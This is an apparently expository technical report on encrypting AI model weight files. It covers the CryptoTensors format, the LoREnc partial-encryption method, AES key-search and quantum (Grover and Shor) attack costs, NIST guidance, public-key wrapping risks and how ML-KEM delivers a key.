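CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues' format with a separate data key for each tensor, extends Safetensors, a widely used format that puts a readable header in front of the weights. To save an encrypted model, the software takes these steps:

1. It encrypts each tensor with AES-256-GCM, using a random data key and a nonce, and wraps the data key with the master key.
2. It writes the nonces, tags and wrapped keys into the header, along with an access policy and the addresses where a loader can obtain the master key and the signing key.
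3. It signs the header.

The encrypted tensors take up the same amount of space as the originals because the nonces and tags are stored in the header. Existing Safetensors software can therefore still open the file, but the weights it reads will be meaningless.

Each data key encrypts only one tensor, so repeating a nonce across tensors would do no harm as long as their keys differ. The master key wraps all 707 data keys of the 32-billion-parameter model, but even with random nonces it would reach GCM's message limit only after about 6 million such files. The 64 GiB limit isn't a problem either, since a tensor would need more than 34 billion 16-bit weights to exceed it.

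To load the model, the software fetches the signing key and checks the header. It then checks the local part of the policy, which might require a particular device, and gets the master key from a file or a key service. A key service checks the signature and its own part of the policy before releasing the key. The software decrypts each tensor when a program first uses it and keeps the plaintext in memory for reuse.

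The loader finds the signing key through an address in the header, which it hasn't yet verified. An attacker who can replace the file could sign a different model with their own key and put that key's address in the header. The loader should therefore accept only signing keys it already trusts. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the file is the latest version. An attacker who controls the machine can skip the local policy, so protection against that attacker depends on the check at the key service.

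Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, repeating each benchmark 20 times. Encryption made the largest model's file only 178 KB bigger. Saving took about 60 per cent longer on average across two methods (to a file and to memory), but writing the largest model to a file with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, took almost twice as long. Loading slowed down much more. These are the results for the largest model:

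| | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to a file with PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Reading all tensors with PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Reading all tensors with NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Loading into the serving software vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Output speed in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

The sixtyfold slowdown in PyTorch is partly due to the test setup. The test machine's hard disk could not have delivered about 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the file was presumably already in memory. The relative slowdown would be smaller on a server that had to fetch the weights from slower storage. Once the model has loaded, encryption has almost no effect on its speed.

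AES accounts for little of the delay. Saving a tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption, of which 0.165 seconds was spent copying the data and 0.046 seconds encrypting it. Loading the same tensor in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds. Copying the data and converting it into a Python object took nearly all the rest. The extra copies also roughly tripled peak memory use in PyTorch.

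At that decryption speed, AES would take about six minutes to process 2 TB on the same machine, and the full loading process about 45 minutes. Zhu and colleagues call the software a proof of concept and plan to remove the redundant copies. A developer could also divide the work among the machines that serve the model.

### Encrypting only part of a model

CryptoTensors lets a developer save time by encrypting only some tensors. In Zhu and colleagues' test on the 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random 10 per cent of the tensors slowed saving by only about 5 per cent. They suggest that encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts gives strong confidentiality. That is reasonable if everything else in the file is already public. Otherwise, a thief could use the readable tensors to train replacements for the encrypted ones. The test measured time and memory, not how hard that would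 be.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, did test this kind of attack, on a method that hides a small but important part of every weight matrix. LoREnc is meant for models on phones and other devices whose owners can inspect the memory. It splits each matrix W into two parts:

W = W̃ + L

L is the best approximation to W of a chosen low rank (4 in most of the tests), so it takes little storage but captures the strongest patterns in the matrix. The developer puts only W̃ on the device as the base model. Authorised users get L mixed into an adapter, part of which stays in protected hardware as a key. The method adds less than 1 per cent to the computation.

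Without the missing part, the model breaks down. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally scores 0.267 on CLIP, a measure of how well a picture matches its description, and LoREnc reduced this to 0.118. Ahn and colleagues then fine-tuned the damaged model for one pass through training sets of different sizes:

| Training examples | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 |
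| 10,000 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 |

Training on 100,000 examples restored about three-quarters of the lost score. Ahn and colleagues emphasise that the model never fully recovered, but a thief might have more data and train for longer. An earlier method in the same test, NNSplitter, failed completely after training on 1,000 examples.

Ahn and colleagues claim only that LoREnc offers practical resistance to the attacks they consider, and say explicitly that they don't aim for cryptographic security, despite the word "encryption" in its name. Each additional batch of training examples helped an attacker against LoREnc, whereas more training data doesn't bring an attacker without an AES key any closer to the plaintext. LoREnc may still be worthwhile on a phone, where decrypting the whole model would leave it readable in memory. But AES needs only minutes for 2 TB, so for files in a developer's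 own storage, partial protection saves too little time to justify the risk.

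## How much margin AES has against faster computers and quantum search

A thief who has an encrypted weight file but not its key can guess keys and easily check each guess, because only the right key reproduces the GCM tag stored beside each chunk. The file's security depends on how many keys the thief would have to try and whether anyone finds a method much faster than trying them all.

### Trying every key

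A computer that tests R keys per second needs

T = 2^n / R

seconds to go through every n-bit key, and on average it finds the right one halfway. If the computer becomes twice as fast, the time falls to 2^n / 2R, which equals 2^(n−1) / R. Each doubling of speed therefore helps the thief exactly as much as a key one bit shorter would.

The table uses a rate of 10^21 keys per second, roughly the scale of the entire Bitcoin mining network. That network would need about 9 billion years to try all AES-128 keys, according to an Ars Technica article from April 2026 that SoylentNews reposted. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since mining machines perform a different calculation and couldn't test AES keys.

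| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 72 microseconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 billion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.7 × 10^48 years |

This kind of search broke DES, the US standard cipher before AES, because its key had only 56 bits. A chip that tests a billion keys per second could try every DES key in a little over two years, and a thousand such chips would need less than a day. According to HS Today's *Federal Partnership for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption*, NIST endorsed DES in 1977, attackers had broken it several times by the late 1990s, and NIST withdrew its approval in 2005. An AES-128 key is 72 bits longer, so the same search would take about 5 × 10^21 times as much work.

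Faster hardware reduces this margin slowly. To search all AES-128 keys in one year, the imaginary network in the table would have to double its speed 33 times, compared with 161 times for AES-256. At one doubling every two years, reaching that speed for AES-128 would take about 67 years. If medical records must stay secret for 50 years, the network's speed would double 25 times in that period at that rate, and an AES-128 search would then still take about 320 years.

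Energy limits probably rule out trying 2^256 keys on ordinary computers. Erasing one bit in such a computer at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If testing a key took only that much energy, far less than real computers use, trying 2^128 keys would take about 270 terawatt-hours, comparable to the annual electricity use of a large European country. Trying 2^256 keys would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years.

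### Attacks that exploit the structure of AES

AES scrambles each 16-byte block in repeated rounds. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table (the S-box), mixes the bytes together and adds a round key derived from the main key. AES-128 has 10 rounds and AES-256 has 14. Cryptanalysts usually attack versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher is too hard to break, and the number of rounds beyond their best attack is a measure of its safety margin.

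Cryptanalysts count an attack as a success if it takes fewer steps than exhaustive search, even if nobody could ever run it. Besides time, an attack needs memory and data, meaning blocks that the attacker must see encrypted under the target key. Many attacks also require the attacker to choose those blocks. The table lists some of the best attacks against a single key. The figures for reduced versions date from 2012.

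| Version attacked | Data (chosen blocks) | Time | Memory | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 | 2^99 | 2^96 | 2^128 |
| AES-128, all rounds | 2^88 | 2^126.1 | 2^8 | 2^128 |
| AES-256, 9 of 14 rounds | 2^120 | 2^203 | 2^203 | 2^256 |
| AES-256, all rounds | 2^40 | 2^254.4 | 2^8 | 2^256 |

The attacks on all rounds come from Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*. Their method groups keys whose calculations overlap, so the attacker can do the shared part once per group. It still has to test every key, so it saves little. For AES-128 it is in theory about 3.7 times faster than exhaustive search, which would cut the 11 billion years in the earlier table to about 3 billion. On Intel processors with built-in AES instructions, an implementation of the attack ran only 17 per cent faster than exhaustive search.

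Later work has barely improved on this. The fastest version for AES-128 takes 2^125.56 steps, but the attacker must first see the encryption of all 2^128 possible blocks. With any less data, the fastest version takes 2^126.16 steps. The equivalent figures for AES-256 are 2^253.87 and 2^254.31. An attack found by an AI system in 2026 also applies only to a reduced version of AES.

A much faster attack on AES-256 than trying every key works only under an unusual assumption. In *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) assumed that the attacker can see data encrypted under several secret keys and knows how those keys differ. The attacker picks pairs of blocks whose differences cancel against the differences between round keys, so that the two encryptions stay the same for part of the cipher. This recovers an AES-256 key with 2^99.5 time and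 data, far below 2^256 and even below the work of searching for an AES-128 key. Schneier's *New Attack on AES* reported an earlier version that took 2^119 steps, which Biryukov and Khovratovich already expected to improve.

A developer can avoid this attack by generating every data key at random, as Zhu and colleagues' format does, because random keys have no relation that an attacker could know or choose. Making each checkpoint's key by adding the checkpoint's number to a master key would be a mistake, because the keys would then be related in a predictable way. To derive many keys from one, a developer should use a key derivation function, which is designed to produce keys that look unrelated.

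### What a thief of a weight file has to work with

Most of these attacks would fail on their data requirements alone. The attack on full AES-128 needs 2^88 blocks, about 2.5 quadrillion times as many as a 2 TB file contains. The biclique attack on AES-256 needs only 2^40 blocks, or 17.6 TB. A developer who encrypted all 52 TB of K2-Horizon's largest set of checkpoints under one key would exceed that volume. However, the thief still wouldn't have chosen the blocks, as the attack requires, and the attack would still take 2^254.4 steps.

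GCM makes it even harder for an attacker to choose the inputs to AES, because AES encrypts only the nonce and counter, which the developer's software sets. Even someone who could insert their own data into a checkpoint before encryption would have no control over those inputs.

A thief may well know some of the plaintext. If a developer encrypts a whole Safetensors file, for example, the thief can predict much of the header. If a company fine-tunes only some layers of an open-weight model, the other layers remain identical to the ones anyone can download. Wherever the thief knows a full 16-byte block of plaintext, XORing it with the matching ciphertext gives the output of AES for a known input.

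Two or three such pairs of input and output are enough to recognise the right key. AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, so about one wrong key will match a given 128-bit output by chance, and a second pair rules it out. AES-256 has 2^128 times as many keys, so it takes three pairs. Variants of the biclique attack also work with two or three known blocks, but for AES-128 they take at least 2^126.16 steps. No published method gets the thief meaningfully closer to the key with more known plaintext, even all 2^37 blocks of the file.

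An attacker might be able to choose blocks elsewhere, such as through a key service that encrypts whatever an authorised account sends it. At a million blocks per second, the service would take about 10 trillion years to encrypt the 2^88 blocks the attack needs. An attacker with that access could more easily ask the service to decrypt the data key.

### How Grover's algorithm searches

Grover's algorithm is the best quantum attack known for recovering an AES key, as Sarah D. (2024) of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery*. Like exhaustive search, it works against any cipher and doesn't exploit the structure of AES. It needs only a few known blocks, so it suits an attacker who has stolen a file.

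The quantum computer starts with all N possible keys in superposition. Each key has an amplitude of 1/√N, and the square of a key's amplitude is the probability of getting that key when the computer is measured. In each step, the computer encrypts the known input under all the keys at once and flips the sign of the amplitude of the key that gives the known output. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the right key's amplitude slightly larger and all the others slightly smaller. After k steps, the chance of measuring the right key is

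p = sin²((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N

This gets close to 1 after about (π/4)√N steps. For AES-128 the number is

(π/4) × √(2^128) = (π/4) × 2^64 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, because each changes the amplitudes left by the previous one. At one microsecond per step, the search would take about 460,000 years. If stopped after a tenth of the work, it has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of finding the key, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary search.

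### Why more quantum computers help so little

A thousand computers can finish an ordinary key search a thousand times faster than one. If M quantum computers running Grover's algorithm split N keys evenly, each still needs (π/4)√(N/M) steps, so the search is only √M times faster. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the search.

In an interview that SoylentNews reposted, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda used a lock with 256 combinations to show that splitting a Grover search increases the total work. One person trying every combination makes 256 attempts, and four people sharing the job make 64 each, which is the same total. With Grover's method, one person needs about 16 steps. Four people splitting the combinations need about 8 steps each, or 32 in total, so they finish in half the time but do twice the work.

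For AES-128, again at one microsecond per step, the figures are:

| Quantum computers | Time | Total machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460,000 years | 460,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 years | 46 million |
| 2.1 × 10^11 | 1 year | 210 billion |

Grover's algorithm would need about 2^64 steps to find an AES-128 key, and a quantum computer must run them in sequence. That is far harder than making 2^64 ordinary guesses, which can be shared among millions of chips and would take a network the size of Bitcoin's a fraction of a second. The common claim that quantum computers halve a key's strength, to 64 bits for AES-128 and 128 bits for AES-256, therefore understates the strength of both. With quantum computers running at the same speed, an attacker would need 7 × 10^49 of them, about half the number of atoms in the Earth, to find an AES-256 key in one year.

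### What each step would cost

Assuming one microsecond per step favors the attacker, because each step includes a complete AES calculation on error-corrected "logical" qubits, each built from many physical ones. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) presented the first full circuits for the search, and researchers have been making them smaller since.

Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, bases his estimate on a circuit that Liao and Luo published in 2025. It uses 724 logical qubits and has a depth of 232 T-gates, meaning that 232 of these relatively slow operations must follow one another in each step. He assumes one microsecond per T-gate, although published estimates run from a few microseconds to tens of microseconds. A single machine would then need about 107 million years. To finish in about ten years,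 the attacker would need

M ≈ 2^47 ≈ 140 trillion

quantum computers, with about 10^17 logical qubits between them, all running without interruption for the whole decade.

Better circuits could reduce the number of machines needed. For a fixed deadline, that number grows with the square of the circuit's depth, so halving the depth cuts it to a quarter. Designers can often reduce depth by using more qubits. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) cites a design by Huang and Sun that encrypts with AES-128 at a depth of 30 T-gates. *Optimal T depth quantum circuits for implementing arbitrary Boolean functions* (2025) reaches the same figure, with a depth of 3 for the S-boxes in each of the 10 rounds. Other designs use fewer qubits instead. The one in *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs* (2025) needs 537 qubits for an AES-128 search step and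 1,180 for AES-256.

Each search step runs the encryption forwards and then backwards, so a depth of 30 becomes about 60. Using 60 instead of 232 cuts the number of machines by a factor of 15, to roughly 9 trillion, before counting any extra qubits. The attack remains far out of reach. Valsorda notes that Liao and Luo's circuit reduced the total resources needed by 7.5 bits compared with Grassl and colleagues' first estimate, a factor of about 180 in ten years. Most of the remaining resources are needed because of the number of keys, which circuit design can't change.

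Public-key cryptography is much more vulnerable to quantum attacks than AES. Valsorda estimates that finding an AES-128 key would take about 2^78 times as much work as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. He compares circuit depth times width for AES with a gate count for the elliptic curve, which exaggerates the ratio, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion.

### NIST's position on AES-128

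NIST uses AES as the yardstick for post-quantum cryptography. A scheme in its lowest security category, category 1, should be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and one in the highest, category 5, at least as hard as AES-256. To estimate the cost of a quantum attack, NIST sets a limit called MAXDEPTH on how many gates can run in sequence. If a search has G gates and depth D, an attacker must split it among (D/MAXDEPTH)² machines to stay within the limit, and the total number of gates becomes

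G × D / MAXDEPTH

For a quantum key search on AES-128, NIST estimated the gate count multiplied by the circuit depth (G × D) at 2^170. Jaques, Naehrig, Roetteler and Virdia later lowered that estimate to about 2^157, according to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation*. A classical key search takes about 2^143 gates.

| MAXDEPTH | Total gates, NIST | Total gates, Jaques and colleagues |
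|---|---|---|
| 2^40, about a year | 2^130 | 2^117 |
| 2^64, about a decade | 2^106 | 2^93 |

If a quantum gate took as much work as a classical one, Grover's algorithm would still beat an ordinary search by a factor of between 2^26 and 2^50 on the newer figures. The larger advantage requires a machine that runs 2^64 gates in a decade, or one every 17 picoseconds, which is some 60,000 times faster than Valsorda assumes. Quantum gates also take much more work than classical ones. Valsorda cites slides from 2024 in which Samuel Jaques, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, estimates that one logical T-gate takes about 2^16 physical operations.

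NIST concludes in its answers to common questions that Grover's algorithm will quite likely give "little or no advantage in attacking AES", and that AES-128 will remain secure for decades. As the gate counts show, that judgement depends on quantum hardware staying expensive. It also assumes that nobody finds a new weakness in AES. In the same answers, NIST describes category 1 as likely secure for the foreseeable future unless quantum computers improve faster than expected, and calls categories 4 and 5 "likely excessive".

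NIST has kept to the 2018 answer on AES. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft of NIST's migration plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) did not expect the move to post-quantum cryptography to require replacing the symmetric standards. Regenscheid (2026) repeated in a March presentation for NIST that symmetric algorithms with at least 128 bits of classical security would stay approved. The final plan, published in October 2026, still places these algorithms in at least category 1, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Valsorda points out that Germany's information security office, the BSI, also recommends AES-128 for new systems.

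### Choosing between 128 and 256 bits

AES-256 is still the better choice for new weight files, mainly because the extra margin adds so little loading time and storage. Its 14 rounds take up to 40 per cent more work than the 10 rounds of AES-128, but AES is a small part of the time it takes to load a model. In Zhu and colleagues' loading test, which used AES-256, switching to AES-128 would have saved at most about 4 per cent of the time, or less than two minutes out of 45 for a 2 TB model. The longer keys would add 11 KB to a file with 707 keys.

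The longer key also helps protect against a thief who has many files. If a developer gives every file its own key and numbers the chunks from zero to make the nonces, AES receives the same first input in every file. If the files also start with the same known 16 bytes, a thief can compute the AES output for a guessed key once and compare it with the outputs from all the stolen files. With a million files, the thief would expect to open one of them after about 2^108 guesses instead of 2^128. The Bitcoin-sized network would take about 10,000 years to do this, so AES-128 still holds, but with less margin than its key length suggests. With AES-256, the same thief would need about 2^236 guesses.

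The stronger reason to use AES-256 is that a developer can't re-encrypt a stolen copy if someone later finds a better attack on AES. An attack a trillion times faster than exhaustive search would reduce AES-128 to about 88 bits, which might be within reach of a very well-funded attacker several decades from now. It would leave AES-256 with about 216 bits. The difference matters little for a frontier model that will be obsolete in two years, but it could matter for a model fine-tuned on medical records. The longer key doesn't guarantee security, because a discovery about the round function both versions share could weaken both, and the related-key attack shows that AES-256 can have weaknesses of its own.

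Valsorda argues against switching to 256-bit keys as a precaution, because every unnecessary change takes engineers' limited time away from replacing public-key cryptography, which quantum computers do threaten. He accepts that encrypting many files under different keys can call for extra margin, but says well-designed protocols already provide it. He also says Grover's algorithm is not why CNSA 2.0, the US government's rules for national security systems, requires 256-bit keys, since an earlier set of rules already required them for top-secret data.

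His argument is convincing for systems that already use AES-128. Their developers have more urgent work than re-encrypting terabytes to guard against Grover's algorithm. The argument is much weaker for a new archive, where choosing AES-256 is usually just a setting. Developers that supply US national security systems have to follow CNSA 2.0 regardless. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency told the owners and vendors of those systems to make it a priority, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

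The wrapping key should also be 256 bits long, because a thief who also has the wrapped data key can attack whichever of the two keys is shorter.

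## Public-key protection of the keys and the quantum threat to it

Comparing key lengths makes sense only if the data key and the wrapping key are both symmetric. If the developer wrapped the data key with RSA, AES-256 does not protect the weights from a thief who has copied the encrypted file and the wrapped key and can break RSA. With RSA-2048, the wrapped key is 256 bytes of ciphertext stored beside the file. The public key is not secret and often appears in a certificate. Once a quantum computer has derived the private key from the public key, the thief can recover the data key with a single RSA decryption.

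The same private key opens every other file whose data key the developer wrapped with the matching public key. If one RSA key pair protected the data keys for all 68 checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model, one quantum computation would expose all 52 TB. A thief using Grover's algorithm against AES would have to start again for each data key.

### Where developers use public keys

Public-key wrapping is useful when the machine that encrypts a file shouldn't be able to decrypt it later. A training cluster can save an encrypted checkpoint, wrap its data key under the archive's public key and delete the unwrapped copy. An intruder who breaks into the cluster a month later finds no key there that can decrypt the older checkpoints. If the cluster had a symmetric wrapping key, the intruder could use it to decrypt them all.

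Transfers between data centres usually rely on elliptic curves. For each connection, each side creates a new key pair and sends the other its public key, and both compute the same symmetric key. Someone who taps the cable can record both public keys and all the traffic, and can decrypt the traffic after breaking either key. If the developer had encrypted the weight file before sending it, the eavesdropper would also need the data key, perhaps from a recorded connection to the key service. Because each connection has its own keys, the attacker must run a separate quantum computation for each connection.

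Backups of HSM keys may be the most valuable target. Operators need a copy of the keys in case the device fails, so the HSM exports them in encrypted form. If it encrypts them under a second HSM's RSA or elliptic-curve public key, anyone who copied the backup could one day use a quantum computer to recover the wrapping keys, and then every data key encrypted under them. Customers who upload their own keys to a cloud key service commonly run the same risk, because they encrypt the upload with the service's RSA public key.

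Developers also rely on public-key signatures to decide which files and machines to trust. An attacker who could forge the signature on a weight file's header could pass off an altered model as genuine. With a forged attestation report, the attacker could pose as an approved enclave and get the data key from the key service. Chip makers also sign firmware, the software built into a device.

### Old recordings and forged signatures

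Switching to a better key-exchange scheme protects future connections but not exchanges that somebody has already recorded. A forged signature, by contrast, works only while somebody still trusts the signing key. If a key service stops accepting elliptic-curve attestation reports in 2029, an attacker with a quantum computer in 2032 can't use a forged one to get a data key.

Developers therefore need to replace key exchange as early as possible, but can leave signatures until shortly before an attacker could forge them. Hardware brings the deadline for replacing signatures forward. MeriTalk reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A root of trust is the key built into a chip for checking the first software it runs. A server bought in 2026 and used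 until 2032 may have to rely on the same key throughout.

Google has prioritized authentication in its move to post-quantum cryptography, which it aims to complete in 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). That order makes sense for a company whose services must constantly check signatures. For an archive of weights, the wrapped keys come first, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting ciphertext to decrypt later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Signatures are less urgent because the developer can re-sign an archived file with a new scheme at any time before the old signature becomes forgeable.

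### How Shor's algorithm recovers a private key

An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly compute the private exponent d, because

e · d ≡ 1 mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

For a 2048-bit N, finding p and q with the best published classical methods would take about 2^112 operations.

Shor's algorithm, from 1994, turns the search for the prime factors of a number N into a search for a repeating pattern. For N = 15, successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the same four repeat, so the period r is 4. 7^4 − 1 is therefore a multiple of 15, and it equals (7^2 − 1)(7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two primes. Some starting numbers give an unusable period,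 and the attacker then picks another.

The period for a 2048-bit N can be hundreds of digits long, so nobody could find it by listing the powers. A quantum computer can find it as follows:

1. It puts a huge range of exponents x into superposition.
2. It computes a^x mod N for all of them at once.
3. It measures the result. Only the exponents that give this result remain, and they lie exactly r apart.
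4. It applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels most of the amplitudes and leaves peaks whose spacing depends on r.
5. It measures again, and an ordinary computer works out r from the position of the peak.

On an elliptic curve, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point Q = dP, where P is a fixed public point. The quantum computer evaluates xP + yQ for many pairs (x, y). Adding d to x and subtracting 1 from y doesn't change the result, because dP − Q = 0. The computer uses the Fourier transform to find this repetition, which reveals d.

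Most of the work in a quantum attack is computing the powers or curve points, and it grows only moderately with key length. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 roughly doubles the logical qubits needed and multiplies the number of operations by about eight. A 256-bit curve is harder than RSA-2048 for ordinary computers to break, but probably easier for a quantum computer because its numbers are much shorter.

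### How large the quantum computer would have to be

In 2021, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney, a Google researcher, estimated that fewer than one million qubits could do it in less than a week, Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*.

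The saving came partly from new arithmetic. The 2021 design needed about 6,200 logical qubits because it worked on full 2048-bit numbers. Gidney's 2025 design instead calculated modulo thousands of small primes, a method from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, and needed only about 1,400. It also packed error-corrected qubits more densely. In exchange, it needed 6.4 billion Toffoli gates (slow three-qubit operations), up from 2.7 billion.

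Estimates fell further in 2026. The table's figures for that year come from Heffernan's *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (2026), which also promotes a vendor's encryption library, and from UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. The French company Alice & Bob published its estimates in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

| Date | Group | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
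|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Google | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| September 2026 | IonQ | 256-bit curve | 19,397 trapped ions | 25.7 days per attempt |
| October 2026 | Iceberg Quantum | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| October 2026 | Alice & Bob | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
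| October 2026 | Alice & Bob | 256-bit curve | 29,588 cat qubits | 61.8 minutes |

The groups assume different kinds of hardware, so these figures don't form a single trend. Google's estimate has passed peer review, whereas Iceberg published its figures on its website without a paper. Alice & Bob's figures depend on cat qubits, which store information in light and suppress one of the two main types of error. The company assumes that such a qubit can run for 100 years without this error, but has reported an average of 44 minutes. If the time were about an hour, the attack on RSA would need roughly 45,000 qubits, which is twice the company's headline figure but less than a twentieth of Gidney's limit.

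Attackers can use fewer qubits if they accept a longer attack. In Alice & Bob's design, 610,530 qubits would break RSA-2048 in an hour and a quarter, and 21,188 would take just over eight days, according to Clubic's *Le chiffrement qui protège les banques en ligne pourrait céder*. Someone trying to steal a Bitcoin payment has about ten minutes before the network confirms it, but a thief who has kept an encrypted model for years can easily wait another month. The smaller, slower machines are therefore the relevant threat to stored weights. They are better suited to attacking an archive under a single public key than a large number of recorded connections. One of IonQ's machines, taking 25.7 days per connection, would need about seven years to break 100 of them.

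AI systems have begun to help design the circuits. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reorganise Gidney's calculation. His version does a separate table lookup for each small prime, while theirs shares each lookup among up to 24. One of their circuits needs 2,433 logical qubits and about 980 million Toffoli gates, which is 70 per cent more qubits but 85 per cent fewer gates than Gidney's published configuration.

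Li and colleagues checked representative circuits across all the small primes used, so the gate counts look sound, but they don't estimate how many physical qubits the attack would need. Sharing the lookups also raises the number of simpler two-qubit gates from about 13 to nearly 90 per Toffoli gate, which could cancel part of the gain on a real machine. Elliptic-curve circuits are shrinking in a similar way. In *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open project, researchers and AI agents compete to improve one step of the attack. By September they had reduced the project's resource measure for that step by 86.1 per cent, according to Heffernan.

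### Existing machines and expected dates

No existing machine comes close to these sizes. Heffernan lists 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios, 120 for IBM's Nighthawk r2, and 12 cat qubits for Alice & Bob's largest error-correction chip. IonQ's estimate is about 200 times Helios's qubit count. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology have used lasers to hold 6,100 atoms in a single array, but the array isn't a computer that can run such calculations.

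The gap would close quickly if quantum computing companies met their targets. In *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward*, inbitcoinwetrust (2026) reports that IonQ's roadmap calls for 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits by 2028, but doubts that the company can keep so many qubits stable for nearly a month. Jacobs reported in 2025 that Quantinuum planned a fully fault-tolerant machine for 2029 and that IBM was aiming for 100,000 qubits by 2033.

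Independent experts have been more cautious. In a 2024 survey by Mosca and Marco Piani, 32 specialists on average put the chance of a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within ten years at between 19 and 34 per cent. They answered before the estimates of 2025 and 2026. Valsorda wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that Google's new estimate for elliptic curves was one of two results that made the change seem more urgent to him. According to a summary on daily.dev, he argues that even a small chance of such a machine by 2030 justifies acting. Plausible dates therefore run from the end of the 2020s to well into the 2040s.

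How much that range matters depends on how long a model must stay secret. If a thief copied an RSA-wrapped model at the end of 2026, a frontier model with a two-year lifetime would be exposed only if a quantum computer able to break RSA existed by the end of 2028, which barely fits even the most optimistic roadmap. An archived model that must stay secret for 20 years would be exposed by any such machine built before the end of 2046. A model fine-tuned on medical records must stay secret for 50 years, and every date in the range falls within that period.

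Attackers may not have to wait for a quantum computer. After an NSA warning in December 2026, Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* said Mozilla was assuming that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. The details are secret. According to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, several cryptographers suspect the weakness is in P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, although one of those it quotes saw no sign of a practical break. If such an attack exists and is expensive, its owner would use it on a few valuable keys, and the key to a frontier developer's archive would be an obvious candidate.

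### How ML-KEM delivers a key

Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. NIST's main standard for delivering keys is ML-KEM, published in 2024. It relies on the difficulty of solving a large set of equations after small random errors are added to the results. The calculations use polynomials with 256 coefficients, each a remainder modulo 3,329.

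Take the case of a training cluster that needs to send a key to an archive:

1. The archive expands a random 32-byte seed into a matrix A. It picks two secret vectors with small coefficients, s and e, and computes t = A·s + e. It publishes the seed and t as its public key and keeps s.
2. The cluster picks a random 32-byte message m. It hashes m together with a hash of the public key, which gives the shared secret K and a second value that fixes its remaining random choices.
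3. The cluster derives small values y, e₁ and e₂, then computes u = Aᵀ·y + e₁ and v = tᵀ·y + e₂ + 1665·m. Each bit of m shifts one coefficient of v by either 0 or 1,665, which is about half of 3,329. The cluster sends u and v, rounded to save space.
4. The archive computes v − sᵀ·u. The large terms cancel and leave 1665·m plus small errors, so it reads a coefficient near 1,665 as 1 and one near 0 as 0.
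5. The archive repeats the cluster's calculation with the m it has recovered. If it gets the same ciphertext, it accepts K. Otherwise it returns an unrelated random-looking key, so that an attacker can't learn about s by sending altered ciphertexts.

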